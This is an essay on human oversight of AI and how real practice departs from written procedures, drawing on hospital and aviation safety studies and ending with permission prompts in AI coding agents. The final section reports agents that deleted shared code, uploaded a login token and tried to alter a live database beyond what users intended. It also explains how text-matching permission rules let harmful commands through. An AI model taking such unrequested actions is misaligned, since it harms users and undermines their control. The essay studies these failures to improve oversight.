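# Human oversight of AI as designed and as practised

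## What is the gap between oversight as designed and oversight as done?

Human oversight of an AI system means that at least one person supervises the system and usually has the authority to change what it does or undo the effects. This is roughly the definition in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), and it covers a wide range of jobs. A doctor who checks a diagnostic program, a programmer who approves a coding tool's commands and an employee who reads chat logs after the event are all overseers. The European Union's AI Act makes such oversight a main means of reducing risk, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Developers also rely on it in their products and in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

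The written procedure for an oversight job can be very short. Suppose that a company has this rule: "A reviewer reads each flagged action and blocks unsafe ones." Whoever wrote it has taken at least six things for granted:

- The reviewer has time to read one action properly before the next arrives.
- The reviewer is still paying attention late in the shift, after a long run of harmless items.
- The reviewer understands the action well enough to tell what it will do.
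- The reviewer reaches an independent judgement and does not simply adopt the system's, or a colleague's.
- The reviewer has the authority to stop the work, and can use it without getting into trouble for the delay.
- Unsafe actions look unsafe.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* draws a similar list from the theory of moral responsibility, holding that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met. The first is causal power, the ability to change the outcome. An overseer lacks this if the stop button is broken or if everybody in the workplace ignores the overseer's objections by default. The second is epistemic access, which means knowing enough about the situation to see when and how to act. The third is self-control, which includes attention. An overseer lacks it if watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.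 The fourth is fitting intentions, which means that the overseer wants to reduce the risk. The company's rule also assumes this, but a reviewer whose pay depends on the number of items cleared may have other intentions. All four conditions are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the job.

The assumption that unsafe items look unsafe is easy to overlook because it concerns the items, not the reviewer. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people an AI coding tool and six short programming tasks each. In a third of the tasks, the tool produced a silent defect, meaning code that broke a requirement but still passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before submitting. The researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants found and repaired the defect in 28 of 71 cases, a catch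 rate (the share of bad items that an overseer stops) of 39 per cent. In 34 of the other 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the result 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily spotted defects that made the checks fail visibly.

In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed the defect, they did some checking beyond the compulsory run, but often not of a kind that could expose it. In one task, the code for a member's bill ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal that, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In five cases participants produced output that exposed the defect but did not see what it meant. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. I would not apply the 39 per cent catch rate to other work,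 since these were short exercises with planted faults and the rate ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another.

### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

Safety researchers have terms for the difference between how a rule describes a reviewer's work and how the reviewer does it. Work-as-imagined is what designers, managers or rule-writers assume people do in a job. Work-as-done is what people in the job actually do in ordinary conditions. Hollnagel (2017), in *Can We Ever Imagine How Work Is Done?*, includes both implicit and explicit assumptions in work-as-imagined, so the term covers more than the written procedure.

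The idea of this gap is older than the terms. Daniellou (2005), in *The French-speaking ergonomists' approach to work activity*, traces it to a French centre that selected adults for training courses around the time of the Second World War. Two of its staff, the neuropsychologist Ombredane and the statistician Faverge, found that the centre's aptitude tests did not correspond to what real jobs involved. Their 1955 book, *L'analyse du travail*, became the founding text of ergonomics in the French-speaking world. Ombredane's introduction distinguishes what a task requires from how the people observed actually meet those requirements. He and Faverge also argued that workers must identify for themselves the signs of how a task's requirements are changing. Daniellou notes that French ergonomists long contrasted "prescribed work" with "real work".

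The English terms "work-as-imagined" and "work-as-done" were used in early discussions of resilience engineering, a school of safety research that studies how people keep a system running under varying conditions as well as how it breaks down. Managers had noticed the difference long before, but they mostly assumed the plan was right. Under the "scientific management" of the early twentieth century, and later methods such as lean manufacturing, a worker who departed from the plan was seen as less efficient. Hollnagel objects that this approach picks up only deviations, usually in one direction. Investigators reconstruct work-as-done after an accident, but almost nobody does so after an ordinary day when everything went well.

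In 2016 the ergonomist Steven Shorrock added two categories to work-as-imagined and work-as-done, in an essay partly preserved in Hodges' Model's *Fallacies of Work as Imagined* (2019), a post on a health-care blog. Work-as-prescribed is the job as rules and procedures lay it down, and work-as-disclosed is the job as people describe it to others. The four partly overlap. In HindSight's *More Views from Elsewhere* (2017), a collection of hospital anecdotes in an air traffic safety magazine, the surgeon Craig McIlhenny shows how they can differ. When a hospital buys a laser, a laser safety supervisor from a distant site who does not know local practice typically writes the operating theatre's policy, and nobody updates it. Where the policy is impractical, the theatre team develops informal workarounds, but when the supervisor visits, the team assures the supervisor that everyone follows the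 rules to the letter. After an accident, the hospital would judge the team by the same outdated rules.

Another contributor, the intensive care doctor Carl Horsley, reports that 28 per cent of the 2,184 policies, procedures and guidelines in one organisation were out of date. People, including those who wrote them, had opened nearly 19 per cent of these documents fewer than five times. These anecdotes come from people who chose to send them in, so they cannot show how common such things are, but they do show why interviews are a weak way to learn about an oversight job. An auditor who asks reviewers how they check an AI system's actions will collect work-as-disclosed, and may learn little beyond what the policy already says.

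Hollnagel distinguishes two kinds of work-as-imagined. Egocentric work-as-imagined concerns one's own job. People start the day with an idea of what they will finish by evening, and when the day goes differently they notice and adjust the plan or the work. Allocentric work-as-imagined concerns what other people do at another time and place, so the planner gets little feedback and has few chances to learn. In one of the hospital anecdotes, the person requesting an X-ray during an operation is required to sign the form, but the surgeon is usually scrubbed and sterile, so the anaesthetist often signs instead. Managers in the radiology department refused to believe that their own radiographers were allowing this. A developer who designs an approval screen for an AI product is in a worse position than those managers, because the people who will use the screen are strangers in other organisations.

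Anyone who prescribes work must also imagine the conditions in which people will do it. Hollnagel calls these imagined conditions the "World-as-Imagined". Rule-writers often assume that they know the working conditions and can keep them within narrow limits. Chip factories and drug manufacturers come close to this level of control, at considerable expense, but most other industries cannot. The company with the one-line rule assumes a certain number of flagged actions per hour, a certain number of reviewers on shift and a filter that flags roughly the right things. If a new version of the AI system triples the number of flags, the rule stays the same, but the reviewer has a third of the time for each action.

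### Agents, permission prompts and kinds of overseer

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Agents can delete files, pass on private data or make payments, so developers often have them ask a person for approval before certain actions. A request to approve one action before it runs is called a permission prompt. The person who answers it is a human in the loop, someone who must approve or can change an AI system's output or action before it takes effect.

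Some researchers use that phrase more narrowly. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, follow a taxonomy by Baum and Laux in which a person in the loop is a necessary part of the process, while a person on the loop stands outside it and can correct it. They can do so live, afterwards from logs, or in advance by limiting what the system may do. On this view, a person who routinely approves every item provides no oversight. More generally, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an eye on AI*, complain that the field has no common understanding of oversight and no well-defined designs for it. Still, five kinds of overseer cover most of the arrangements in use, and they do not all depend on the same assumptions.

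Permission prompts make the user the overseer. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) distinguishes oversight staff from the users who operate a system, but with agents one person fills both roles. That person must judge whether each of the agent's actions is safe while trying to finish a task. Lack of time and attention is a bigger problem than lack of authority, since the user can always refuse. Mitchell and colleagues describe agents that produce material faster than anyone can meaningfully review it, and users who approve prompt after prompt until they stop paying close attention, which practitioners call approval fatigue. Users may also not understand what an agent is doing when it works in a field they do not know.

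People employed to oversee an AI system often work from its logs. This depends on their attention, because the work is repetitive, and on their authority, because the system has already acted by the time they read the logs. Faas and colleagues followed eight university tutors for three months as each reviewed at least five conversations a week between an AI learning assistant and the 159 students of a statistics course. The tutors' feedback was added to the assistant only once, because the lecturer first wanted to see how good it was. The tutors disliked the repetition and doubted whether their interventions mattered, and a redesigned interface did not remove that doubt. This is a case study of eight people on one course, but any reviewer who cannot see what a correction changes has the same reason to doubt that it matters.

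*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) names the typical overseers as domain experts, such as doctors or engineers, and specialists trained to detect AI failures. Domain experts are chosen because they can judge whether an output is right. Their expertise provides much of the understanding that oversight needs, so the main remaining concern is whether their checks are independent. A second check is independent if the person making it has not been told the first person's or the machine's answer, and primed if they have. Many AI products show the expert the system's answer at the start, so every check is primed. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI system more readily when they see its decision before forming their own. People are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for themselves.

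Raters compare or score a model's answers, and developers use these ratings to train the model. Raters don't stop the model from doing anything, so their authority hardly matters, but they do need to recognise worse answers within the time the developer allows for each comparison. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style or the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. If raters make the same mistake, their ratings reward the model for fluency or citations instead of accuracy.

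Developers' monitoring staff read records of what a model has done, usually after software has picked out the suspicious ones. In that case, a bad item is caught only if both the software and the person find it suspicious. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* lists this preselection among the things that can help overseers, because it leaves them fewer cases to study. That seems right, but it also means they don't see whatever the software lets through. Monitoring staff also depend on authority, since their alarms are of little use if nobody in the company has to act on them.

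Researchers have only recently begun to study how far these assumptions hold when people oversee AI systems in real settings. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice*, find that most writing on AI oversight is either conceptual or based on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. Much of the literature is therefore itself about work-as-imagined.

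### When the procedure is the worse of the two

A gap between work-as-imagined and work-as-done is not by itself a fault. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) point out that a standard procedure is itself work-as-imagined, and that departing from it can be safer than complying, particularly in situations its writers did not foresee. They describe a study of operating theatres that had received new equipment for monitoring heart bypass patients. Before each operation, staff had to plug in the cables, label the channels, zero the sensors and rearrange the screen to be able to follow rapid changes in blood pressure. They came to call the result the "normal" screen, although the machine showed it only after someone had repeated the whole routine.

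In the HindSight collection, the anaesthetist Alistair Hellewell describes patients who arrive with a burst abdominal artery. The standard safety steps suit planned surgery, but the team commonly shortens them for these patients, who would otherwise bleed to death. An investigation may reprimand the staff for shortening the steps if the patient dies, but often nobody records the change if the patient lives.

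Departures can also cause harm. Ken Spearpoint, a consultant nurse, writes in the same collection that doctors almost always push too much air into patients' lungs during resuscitation, despite repeated guidelines and systematic training. Anaesthetists who are asked about the practice know it is harmful, but they do not notice themselves doing it and do not usually recognise it afterwards.

Both sorts of departure occur among people who use AI. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve regular users about times when they had accepted an AI system's output without careful evaluation. Some had decided that a low-stakes task did not deserve more effort, which is often sensible, since checking every line would use up much of the time the tool saves. Others had stopped checking without noticing. One of them realised this only after finding that an article the AI had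 cited did not exist.

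## How often do people depart from safety procedures, and why?

Rates of departure from procedure have to come from direct observation of people at work, not from anecdotes or interviews. Two hospital studies and an archive of airline flights are large enough to provide these rates.

### What observers have counted

A children's hospital in Sydney required two nurses to check most medicines before a child received them. The second nurse had to independently verify the order, the dose for the child's weight, the calculation and the prepared drug, among other things. The written policy explained this at length and included a flow chart of each nurse's role.

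Trained observers spent 22 weeks in 2016 on nine of the hospital's wards. They watched 298 nurses, over 95 per cent of those wards' nursing staff, give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. A reviewer who did not know which doses had received a second check then compared the observers' records with the children's charts to find the errors.

The policy required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of them (1.0 per cent). For 3,296 (92.5 per cent) the check was primed, meaning that one nurse gave the other the details for at least one step. The remaining 231 doses had an incomplete check or none. Nearly every dose departed from the policy as the hospital defined it, but an inspector counting second signatures would probably have found compliance above 90 per cent.

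There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double-check and 71 per 100 without one. The count is high because it includes every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy except wrong timing, and one dose can contain several errors. After adjusting for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, the researchers found an odds ratio of 0.89 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), where 1 would mean equal odds of an error with and without a double-check. Double-checking could therefore still have a moderate benefit or cause slight harm, and the comparison included only 231 doses without a full check.

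The study included too few independent checks to show whether they prevent errors. In a separate randomised simulation, 7 of 21 pairs of nurses in the double-checking group noticed planted errors, against 2 of 22 pairs in the single-checking group. A second person may help, though most pairs in both groups missed the errors. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) covers 13 studies. Three were of good quality, and only one of those linked double-checking to fewer errors. Reported adherence ranged from 52 to 97 per cent of doses, but only three of the 13 studies reported whether and how they separated independent checks from primed ones, so some of the high figures may describe checks like those in Sydney.

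The other hospital study concerned barcode-assisted medication, in which a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging, and the computer raises an alert if they do not match the prescription. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020) used observations from four of the eight Dutch hospitals that had such a system when the study began. Three pharmacy students accompanied 272 nurses on their rounds between 2014 and 2016. The nurses knew they were being observed but not exactly what the students were recording.

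The students saw at least one workaround, an informal practice for getting past an obstacle in the official procedure, in 3,633 of 5,793 doses (62.7 per cent). Procedural workarounds, such as not scanning at all, made up 36 per cent of the workarounds. Another 28 per cent related to scanning the patient, for example when the patient had no wristband, and 11 per cent to scanning the drug. Some nurses scanned drugs for several patients at once or ignored the computer's alerts.

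Workarounds varied most with staffing. The adjusted odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high with six or more patients per nurse as with five or fewer (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 10.8). Before adjustment, nurses used workarounds for 85 per cent of doses in the busier condition and 45 per cent in the other, which is nearly twice as often, not 5.6 times. The odds were also 3.6 times as high on the evening round as on the morning round. Nurses with over two years' experience used workarounds about as often as newer nurses.

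These findings don't prove that more nurses would mean fewer workarounds. The four hospitals averaged between four and seven patients per nurse and each used different software, so differences between hospitals may explain part of the apparent effect of workload. *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), an earlier analysis of the same doses, has a similar problem. It found that workarounds were associated with medication errors (adjusted odds ratio 3.06), but 78 per cent of the errors were omitted doses, and an overstretched nurse may both skip scans and miss doses without one causing the other.

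In a line operations safety audit, trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary airline flights. Crews take part voluntarily, and the airline does not punish them for what the observer records. *Intentionally Noncompliant* (Werfelman, 2013) reports a talk by James Klinect, chief executive of a company that had collected more than 20,000 of these observations at over 70 airlines. Observers recorded at least one intentional departure from procedure on 49 per cent of the flights. Common ones were running a checklist from memory and leaving out altitude callouts.

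Flights without an intentional departure from procedure averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, flights with one averaged 3.9, and flights with two or more averaged 7.5. All of them faced about the same number of threats, such as bad weather or difficult instructions from air traffic control, so harder flights do not obviously explain the difference. The way observers classify errors might explain some of it. They cannot ask pilots what they meant, so they infer intention from remarks and repetition. If a crew misses four or five callouts in one phase of flight, the observer records a single intentional departure. A crew that was merely inattentive could therefore score high on both counts. The figures are simple averages from a conference talk by the head of a company whose business is collecting such data.

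Newer figures from military transport flights are similar. In *What Intentional Non-Compliance Tells Us About System Safety*, Cord and Powell (2024) analysed 700 cockpit observations from the US Air Mobility Command between 2019 and 2023 and found an intentional departure from procedure on 40 per cent of flights. Powell works for the contractor that audits the command.

These percentages cannot be used to rank the workplaces. A flight contains many prescribed steps and a dose only a few, so 49 per cent of flights is not comparable with 62.7 per cent of doses. Stricter rules also produce more departures. If the Sydney policy had required only that two nurses go through the steps, the departure rate would have been 6.5 per cent instead of 99. Nor can any of these rates serve as an estimate for people who oversee AI systems, whose rules, workloads and share of bad items are different, though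 the causes are more likely to apply.

### Pressure, poor fit and drift

Most people who knowingly depart from a safety procedure are trying to get something else done. In Sydney each double-check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, or roughly 133 nurse-hours a day across the hospital. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, found that the main barriers included interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the check is unnecessary. Nurses in Sydney were more likely to do the required checks at weekends, perhaps because they could find a free colleague more easily.

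Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, suggests why people tend to put punctuality and output ahead of safety when they conflict. Punctuality and output are easy to measure, but it is much harder to measure how far a shortcut has reduced safety. Aircraft mechanics may have half an hour to prepare a plane with several faults for its next flight. Their supervisors take a signature to mean that the mechanic followed the procedure, while the mechanics take it to mean that they got the job done, if necessary without the right tools or parts. A reviewer of AI outputs is in a similar position if their manager sees only the number of items cleared, because the manager will notice delays but not superficial checks.

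Sometimes staff cannot follow the procedure as written. For example, a nurse cannot scan a wristband that the patient isn't wearing. Van der Veen and colleagues note that when a nurse dissolves a powdered drug in an infusion bag, the barcode may be left on the vial. The odds of a workaround were 28 per cent higher for drugs that patients did not take by mouth. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, a review of interview and observation studies, also describes problems with unusable barcodes, inflexible software and interruptions. But missing barcodes can't explain every workaround. In the Dutch hospitals, workarounds were not significantly more or less common when at least 99 per cent of the drugs had a barcode.

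Even a sound procedure is written for a type of case, and somebody has to fit it to the case at hand. Dekker's example is the checklist that pilots complete before landing. A computer could carry out most of the items, such as lowering the wheels, but no airliner's checklist was fully automatic when Dekker wrote, because approaches differ in timing and workload and fitting in the steps takes judgement. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, a paper from Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, adds that people often write an instruction for one task in isolation, while the worker has several under way. Civil servants who want to strike without walking out exploit this by working to rule, which means disrupting the work by following the instructions exactly.

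Rasmussen also explains how people can drift away from a procedure they once followed. He pictures work as taking place within three boundaries, beyond which the organisation fails economically, the workload becomes unacceptable, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers press for efficiency and workers look for the least effort, which moves work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. People keep trying small variations in how they do the job, and under these pressures the variations add up to a steady movement towards the limit of safe work. A safety campaign can counter this, but only for as long as somebody keeps it going.

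Layers of protection make this movement harder to notice. Suppose one item in 1,000 is dangerous and a reviewer clears 500 items without reading them. The chance that none of them is dangerous is 0.999 to the power of 500, or about 61 per cent. If a later filter stops nine out of ten dangerous items, the chance that the shortcut has no visible consequence rises to about 95 per cent. The reviewer will probably conclude that the shortcut is harmless. The people who maintain the filter may conclude the same about a shortcut of their own if they trust the reviewer to make up for it. Rasmussen argues that layered defences tend to degenerate over time where pressure to save money dominates. Before a ferry capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, people in different parts of the business had made separate decisions about the ship's equipment, passenger numbers, schedules and crew working patterns. Each was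 trying to save money or time locally, and nobody had an overview of all the decisions.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the decisions that preceded the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, called a related process the normalisation of deviance. Each small departure from the rule that succeeds becomes the new norm, so the next departure is also only a small step. The people involved do not feel they are breaking rules, because they are doing what their colleagues do and expect. Scott Snook, who studied how American fighter jets came to shoot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, used the term practical drift for the way local practice slowly moves away from written rules. Dekker draws on both in listing the conditions for drift. One is a rule written for the worst case, which does not match the work on most days and so creates pressure for change from the start.

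Drift is hard to confirm, because its best-known cases are disasters. Investigators who start from an accident will find departures before it, but they might have found just as many before a safe outcome. The two hospital studies did not follow a group of nurses from the day a rule came in, and the airline figures are averages over many years, so they show a gap between rules and practice but not how it developed. The airline archive does record experiences that would encourage drift. Crews made unstable approaches on 4 per cent of flights. An approach is unstable when the plane's speed, rate of descent or position is outside set limits shortly before landing. Crews broke off the landing in 3 per cent of these cases, carried on and landed uneventfully in 87 per cent, and landed long, short or well off the centre of the runway in the remaining 10 per cent.

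### Attention, rare faults and trust in the machine

People sometimes depart from a procedure without deciding to. Those who watch for occasional signals usually detect fewer of them as the watch goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Similarly, someone who repeats a check many times a day can end up saying the words and making the gestures without comparing anything. A cancer centre in Singapore stopped requiring double-checks after staff became concerned that the procedure had turned into a chant.

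The observational studies are weak evidence on whether tiredness leads nurses to depart from procedure. More workarounds on the evening round could reflect tired nurses or a busy ward. In Sydney, nurses were more likely after six in the evening to double-check drugs that did not require it, which does not look like fading attention.

Rare targets cause a separate difficulty. Anyone who checks a stream of items must decide, consciously or not, how long to look at each one and how much evidence to require before raising the alarm. If one item in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who clears everything is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Over 10,000 items, a careful reviewer who catches 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the harmless ones raises about 209 alarms, of which 9 are correct. Colleagues will complain about the other 200. The reviewer can reduce the complaints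 by requiring stronger signs of danger, but will then miss more of the dangerous items.

Errors were common in Sydney, so rarity cannot explain why double-checks made so little difference there. Even when faults are frequent, people miss many of them. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a hospital simulation with planted faults, only 55 per cent of participants noticed a drug of the wrong strength or form, and the same share noticed a documented allergy. Participants completed a median of one of the seven items in the double-check. They would probably have caught even fewer faults, as a share of the total, if faults had been rare.

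Automation bias takes two forms. A person may act on a wrong output without checking it, or may overlook a problem because the system gave no warning. Neither requires laziness, because someone who has seen a system give 200 correct answers in a row has little reason to spend ten minutes checking the next.

Klinect's figures offer some indirect evidence. Crews mismanaged the detection of automation errors 46 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for sudden aircraft malfunctions and 12 per cent for thunderstorms. In these audits, an error or threat counts as mismanaged if the outcome was bad, whatever the crew did. The high figure for automation errors may not come from misplaced trust, because a malfunction often sets off a warning, whereas a wrong number in the flight computer looks much like a right one.

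People can also err by ignoring a system's warnings, as the nurses did with the barcode alerts. If most alerts are needless, staff will learn to dismiss them. In a Sydney study, the odds of nurses doing a required double-check were 28 per cent lower when they used the electronic medication system instead of paper charts. They may have trusted the computer to catch mistakes, but the researchers suggest another reason: both nurses had to log on to record the check.

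In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation can make the human part of a job harder. Hollnagel and Dekker summarise her argument as a set of ironies, meaning solutions that make the problem worse. The more advanced an automatic system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution becomes. Designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, often without adequate support. An organisation installs the automatic system because it is cheaper or more reliable than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure it works.

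Monitoring takes skill, because an unskilled monitor would not know what to look for and could not take over. But if the machine does the job every day, the monitor gets little practice at it. Better automation does not remove the problem, since it leaves fewer faults to learn from, and those that remain may be the hardest to see. Hollnagel and Dekker also discuss the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The manufacturer had insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no further training, and nobody had told them about the software that could push the plane into a dive, so closer attention could hardly have made up for what they had not been taught.

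### Relying on the other checker

Two checks seem safer than one because an error gets through only if both fail. If each checker misses 10 per cent of errors and their misses are unrelated, the two together miss 1 per cent. Priming makes the second checker more likely to miss an error that the first has missed. If the second checker always accepts what the first one says, it misses every error the first missed, and the pair still misses 10 per cent of errors.

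People may also take less care because they know that somebody else is checking. If two people each relax enough to miss 30 per cent of errors, then even fully independent checks let 9 per cent through, which is hardly better than one careful person would do alone.

*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 drug ordering or preparation errors that staff could still have caught at the double-check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses went over the incorrect step together but did not notice the error. In the randomised simulation with pairs of nurses, some second nurses reassured a colleague whose doubts were justified, or hurried her along. A check can also fail if a junior nurse defers to a senior one. Klinect reports that the monitoring pilot rarely calls out a speed deviation while the other pilot is flying by hand, but could not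 say why.

### Violation or skilled adaptation?

Safety researchers disagree about how to view departures from procedure. In *Working to rule, or working safely?*, Hale and Borys sort the literature since 1986 into two paradigms. In one, rules are fixed limits that experts set from above, and a violation is bad behaviour that managers should suppress. In the other, rules are local and changeable, and the workers who make them are the experts. Hale and Borys favour combining the two.

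Much of the case for strict compliance comes from accidents. Dekker cites a study for an aircraft manufacturer that identified pilots' deviation from basic procedure as a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. But a study that looks only at accidents cannot show that deviation makes flying less safe, because safe flights may contain as many deviations. Dekker adds that some dangerous work goes well with hardly any written procedures. Crews on American aircraft carriers had a remarkable safety record, although they worked out much of their routine at sea and wrote little of it down. In the Mann Gulch forest fire of 1949, the firefighters who died were those who obeyed the instruction to carry their tools everywhere.

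The carrier example has limits, because crews like these learn from one another in daily practice, while someone newly hired to approve an AI system's actions may have no experienced colleagues to learn from.

Dekker describes a double bind, but does not conclude that people should ignore procedures. People may be blamed for rigidity if they stick to a rule that no longer fits, or for disobedience if they improvise and fail. Stricter enforcement makes this worse, because people then wait for more evidence before they adapt, and they may not have the time. Dekker's example is an airliner near Halifax, Nova Scotia, whose crew noticed smoke in the cockpit in 1998. The co-pilot wanted to descend quickly and dump fuel early, but the captain insisted on going through the checklists for smoke and fire. The fire spread until nobody could control the aircraft, and all 229 people on board died. It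 is uncertain whether the co-pilot's plan would have worked.

Hollnagel and Dekker go further, arguing that systems work mostly because people vary what they do to make up for what the designers failed to foresee. Trying to remove that variation would leave those gaps open. *Advancing Aviation Safety Through In-Time Safety Management* (Samu and Kiernan, 2025) supports a similar view. It finds that pilots have to intervene on about 20 per cent of flights to manage malfunctions, a kind of success that accident statistics leave out. However, airlines have procedures for many malfunctions, so a pilot who intervenes may be following them exactly.

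Hollnagel contrasts "Safety-I", the effort to prevent things from going wrong, with "Safety-II", which starts from how things usually go right. In *Safety III* (2020), the engineer Nancy Leveson objects that Safety-I has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. She wants designers to build controls into a system that eliminate hazards or limit their effects. According to Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020), a blog post on the disagreement, Leveson attributes accidents to errors in design and rejects "human error" as an explanation. She therefore does not side with managers who blame their staff, but she differs from Hollnagel on how much a safe system should depend on people's improvisation.

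Leveson's *Safety-III* (2026) has since applied the approach to health care, again in contrast to Safety-II. Others have joined the debate, including Cooper (2020), whose *The Emperor has no clothes* criticizes Safety-II and related schools. Haavik (2021) notes in *Debates and politics in safety science* that the core arguments have been remarkably stable over the years, which suggests that the two sides have not been settling them with data.

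The three observational studies at least partly test the view that departures are violations that endanger people. If they are, they should be associated with more errors. They were in the Dutch hospitals and on the airline flights, subject to the doubts about overwork and coding. The Sydney study provides little evidence on this, because almost everyone broke the rule on independence, leaving no compliant group for comparison. Managers who see violations as bad behaviour would also expect them to depend on the individual. The Dutch results fit this poorly, because experience made no difference. A lack of discipline is also not the most likely cause when nurses use workarounds for 85 per cent of doses on busy wards.

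The adaptation view implies that people's own judgement adds something to the rule. In the Sydney study, a double-check was optional for 1,577 of the doses, and nurses chose to do one for 416. The checked doses had 29 errors per 100, against 37 per 100 for the rest (adjusted odds ratio 0.71, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.54 to 0.95). Only seven of the checks were independent. Nurses with under two years' experience were more likely to ask for a check, perhaps because they were unsure of the dose and could tell a colleague what worried them. These results give modest support for judgement over compulsion, but the drugs carried lower risks and the confidence interval overlaps widely with the one for compulsory checks, so the study does not establish that a chosen check works better than a required one.

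Priming is hard to describe as a skilled adaptation. Nothing in the Sydney study suggests that nurses weighed the value of an independent check against the time it took, and the researchers thought some of them might not have read or fully understood the policy. Scanning several patients' drugs together saves time but gives up much of the protection that scanning provides. Debono, Greenfield and colleagues (2013), in *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that workarounds can both enable and compromise care. Nurses used them partly to appear competent and to get on with colleagues. Few of the studies measured the effects of workarounds, so the adaptation view has many good examples but little quantitative evidence to support it.

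The military flights are evidence for both sides. Cord and Powell treat departures as a sign of a flawed process, and the command has used them to simplify checklists and change aircraft systems. Crews mismanaged an intentional departure on only 10 per cent of flights, and this rarely reduced safety margins, but that 10 per cent is a quarter of the flights on which a departure occurred.

Leveson's emphasis on design fits the missing wristbands and crowded wards, which individual nurses could do little about. But this view may be hard to test, because one can describe almost any departure from procedure as a design error afterwards.

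People are more likely to depart from a procedure skilfully if they soon see the result. The operating theatre staff who rearranged their monitoring screen before each heart operation could tell within minutes whether they could follow the patient's blood pressure. A nurse who reads out a dose to a colleague learns nothing from an error they both miss. People who review an AI system's output are usually in a position closer to the nurse's. Unless they later learn which of the items they cleared were bad, years without apparent trouble are poor evidence that their shortcuts are safe.

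## What do people do when an AI agent asks for approval?

People who program with an AI agent may answer dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, often in the middle of other work, and most answers have no consequence they would notice. Rasmussen's account of drift implies that they will answer less and less carefully. Much of the evidence on whether they do comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. Outside researchers have added surveys and experiments, most since August 2026.

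### How a permission prompt works

In its manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, the prompt shows the command "npm test", which runs a project's tests, with a short description ("Run the test suite"). The user can approve the command once, approve it together with later commands that begin the same way, approve it and switch to auto mode, or refuse. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews the actions instead of the user. If the user refuses without adding a comment, the agent stops and waits.

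Some actions don't lead to a prompt. Claude Code has a fixed list of read-only commands, such as those that list a folder or search a file, and it normally runs them without asking. Users can also write rules that allow a type of command, forbid it or always require a prompt. Choosing "don't ask again" for a command saves a rule that allows it in future sessions on the same project. These rules match the text of a command, not its effect. Some tools run whatever command follows their name, so a user who allows every command that starts with "devbox run" also allows "devbox run" followed by a command to delete the whole folder.

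According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article from March 2026, asking before the agent runs commands or modifies files keeps users safe. The company's internal incident log includes examples of what it wants to prevent. One agent misread an instruction and deleted shared copies of code, another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to alter a database that a live service depends on. Each agent acted on its own initiative in a way the user had not intended. An attentive user could have stopped all three, but only by working out what the command would do and comparing that with the original request.

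Most approval prompts do little to help users judge what they are approving. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, finds that the typical prompt in released products is a raw command on a single line, the format that gives users the least information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it allows the script to do anything its code contains, and the prompt doesn't show that code.

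Manual approval was Claude Code's default until August 2026. Anthropic's *permission modes* explains that auto mode has since become the starting mode for interactive sessions, first on most plans and, in current versions, on all of them. Anthropic justified the change partly with data on how people had been using manual approval.

### What the approval rate leaves open

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. In March, the company had put the figure at 93 per cent. Anthropic concedes that most of the commands were probably safe, but thinks the rate is high enough to suggest that many users click by reflex. By contrast, it reports that users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents.

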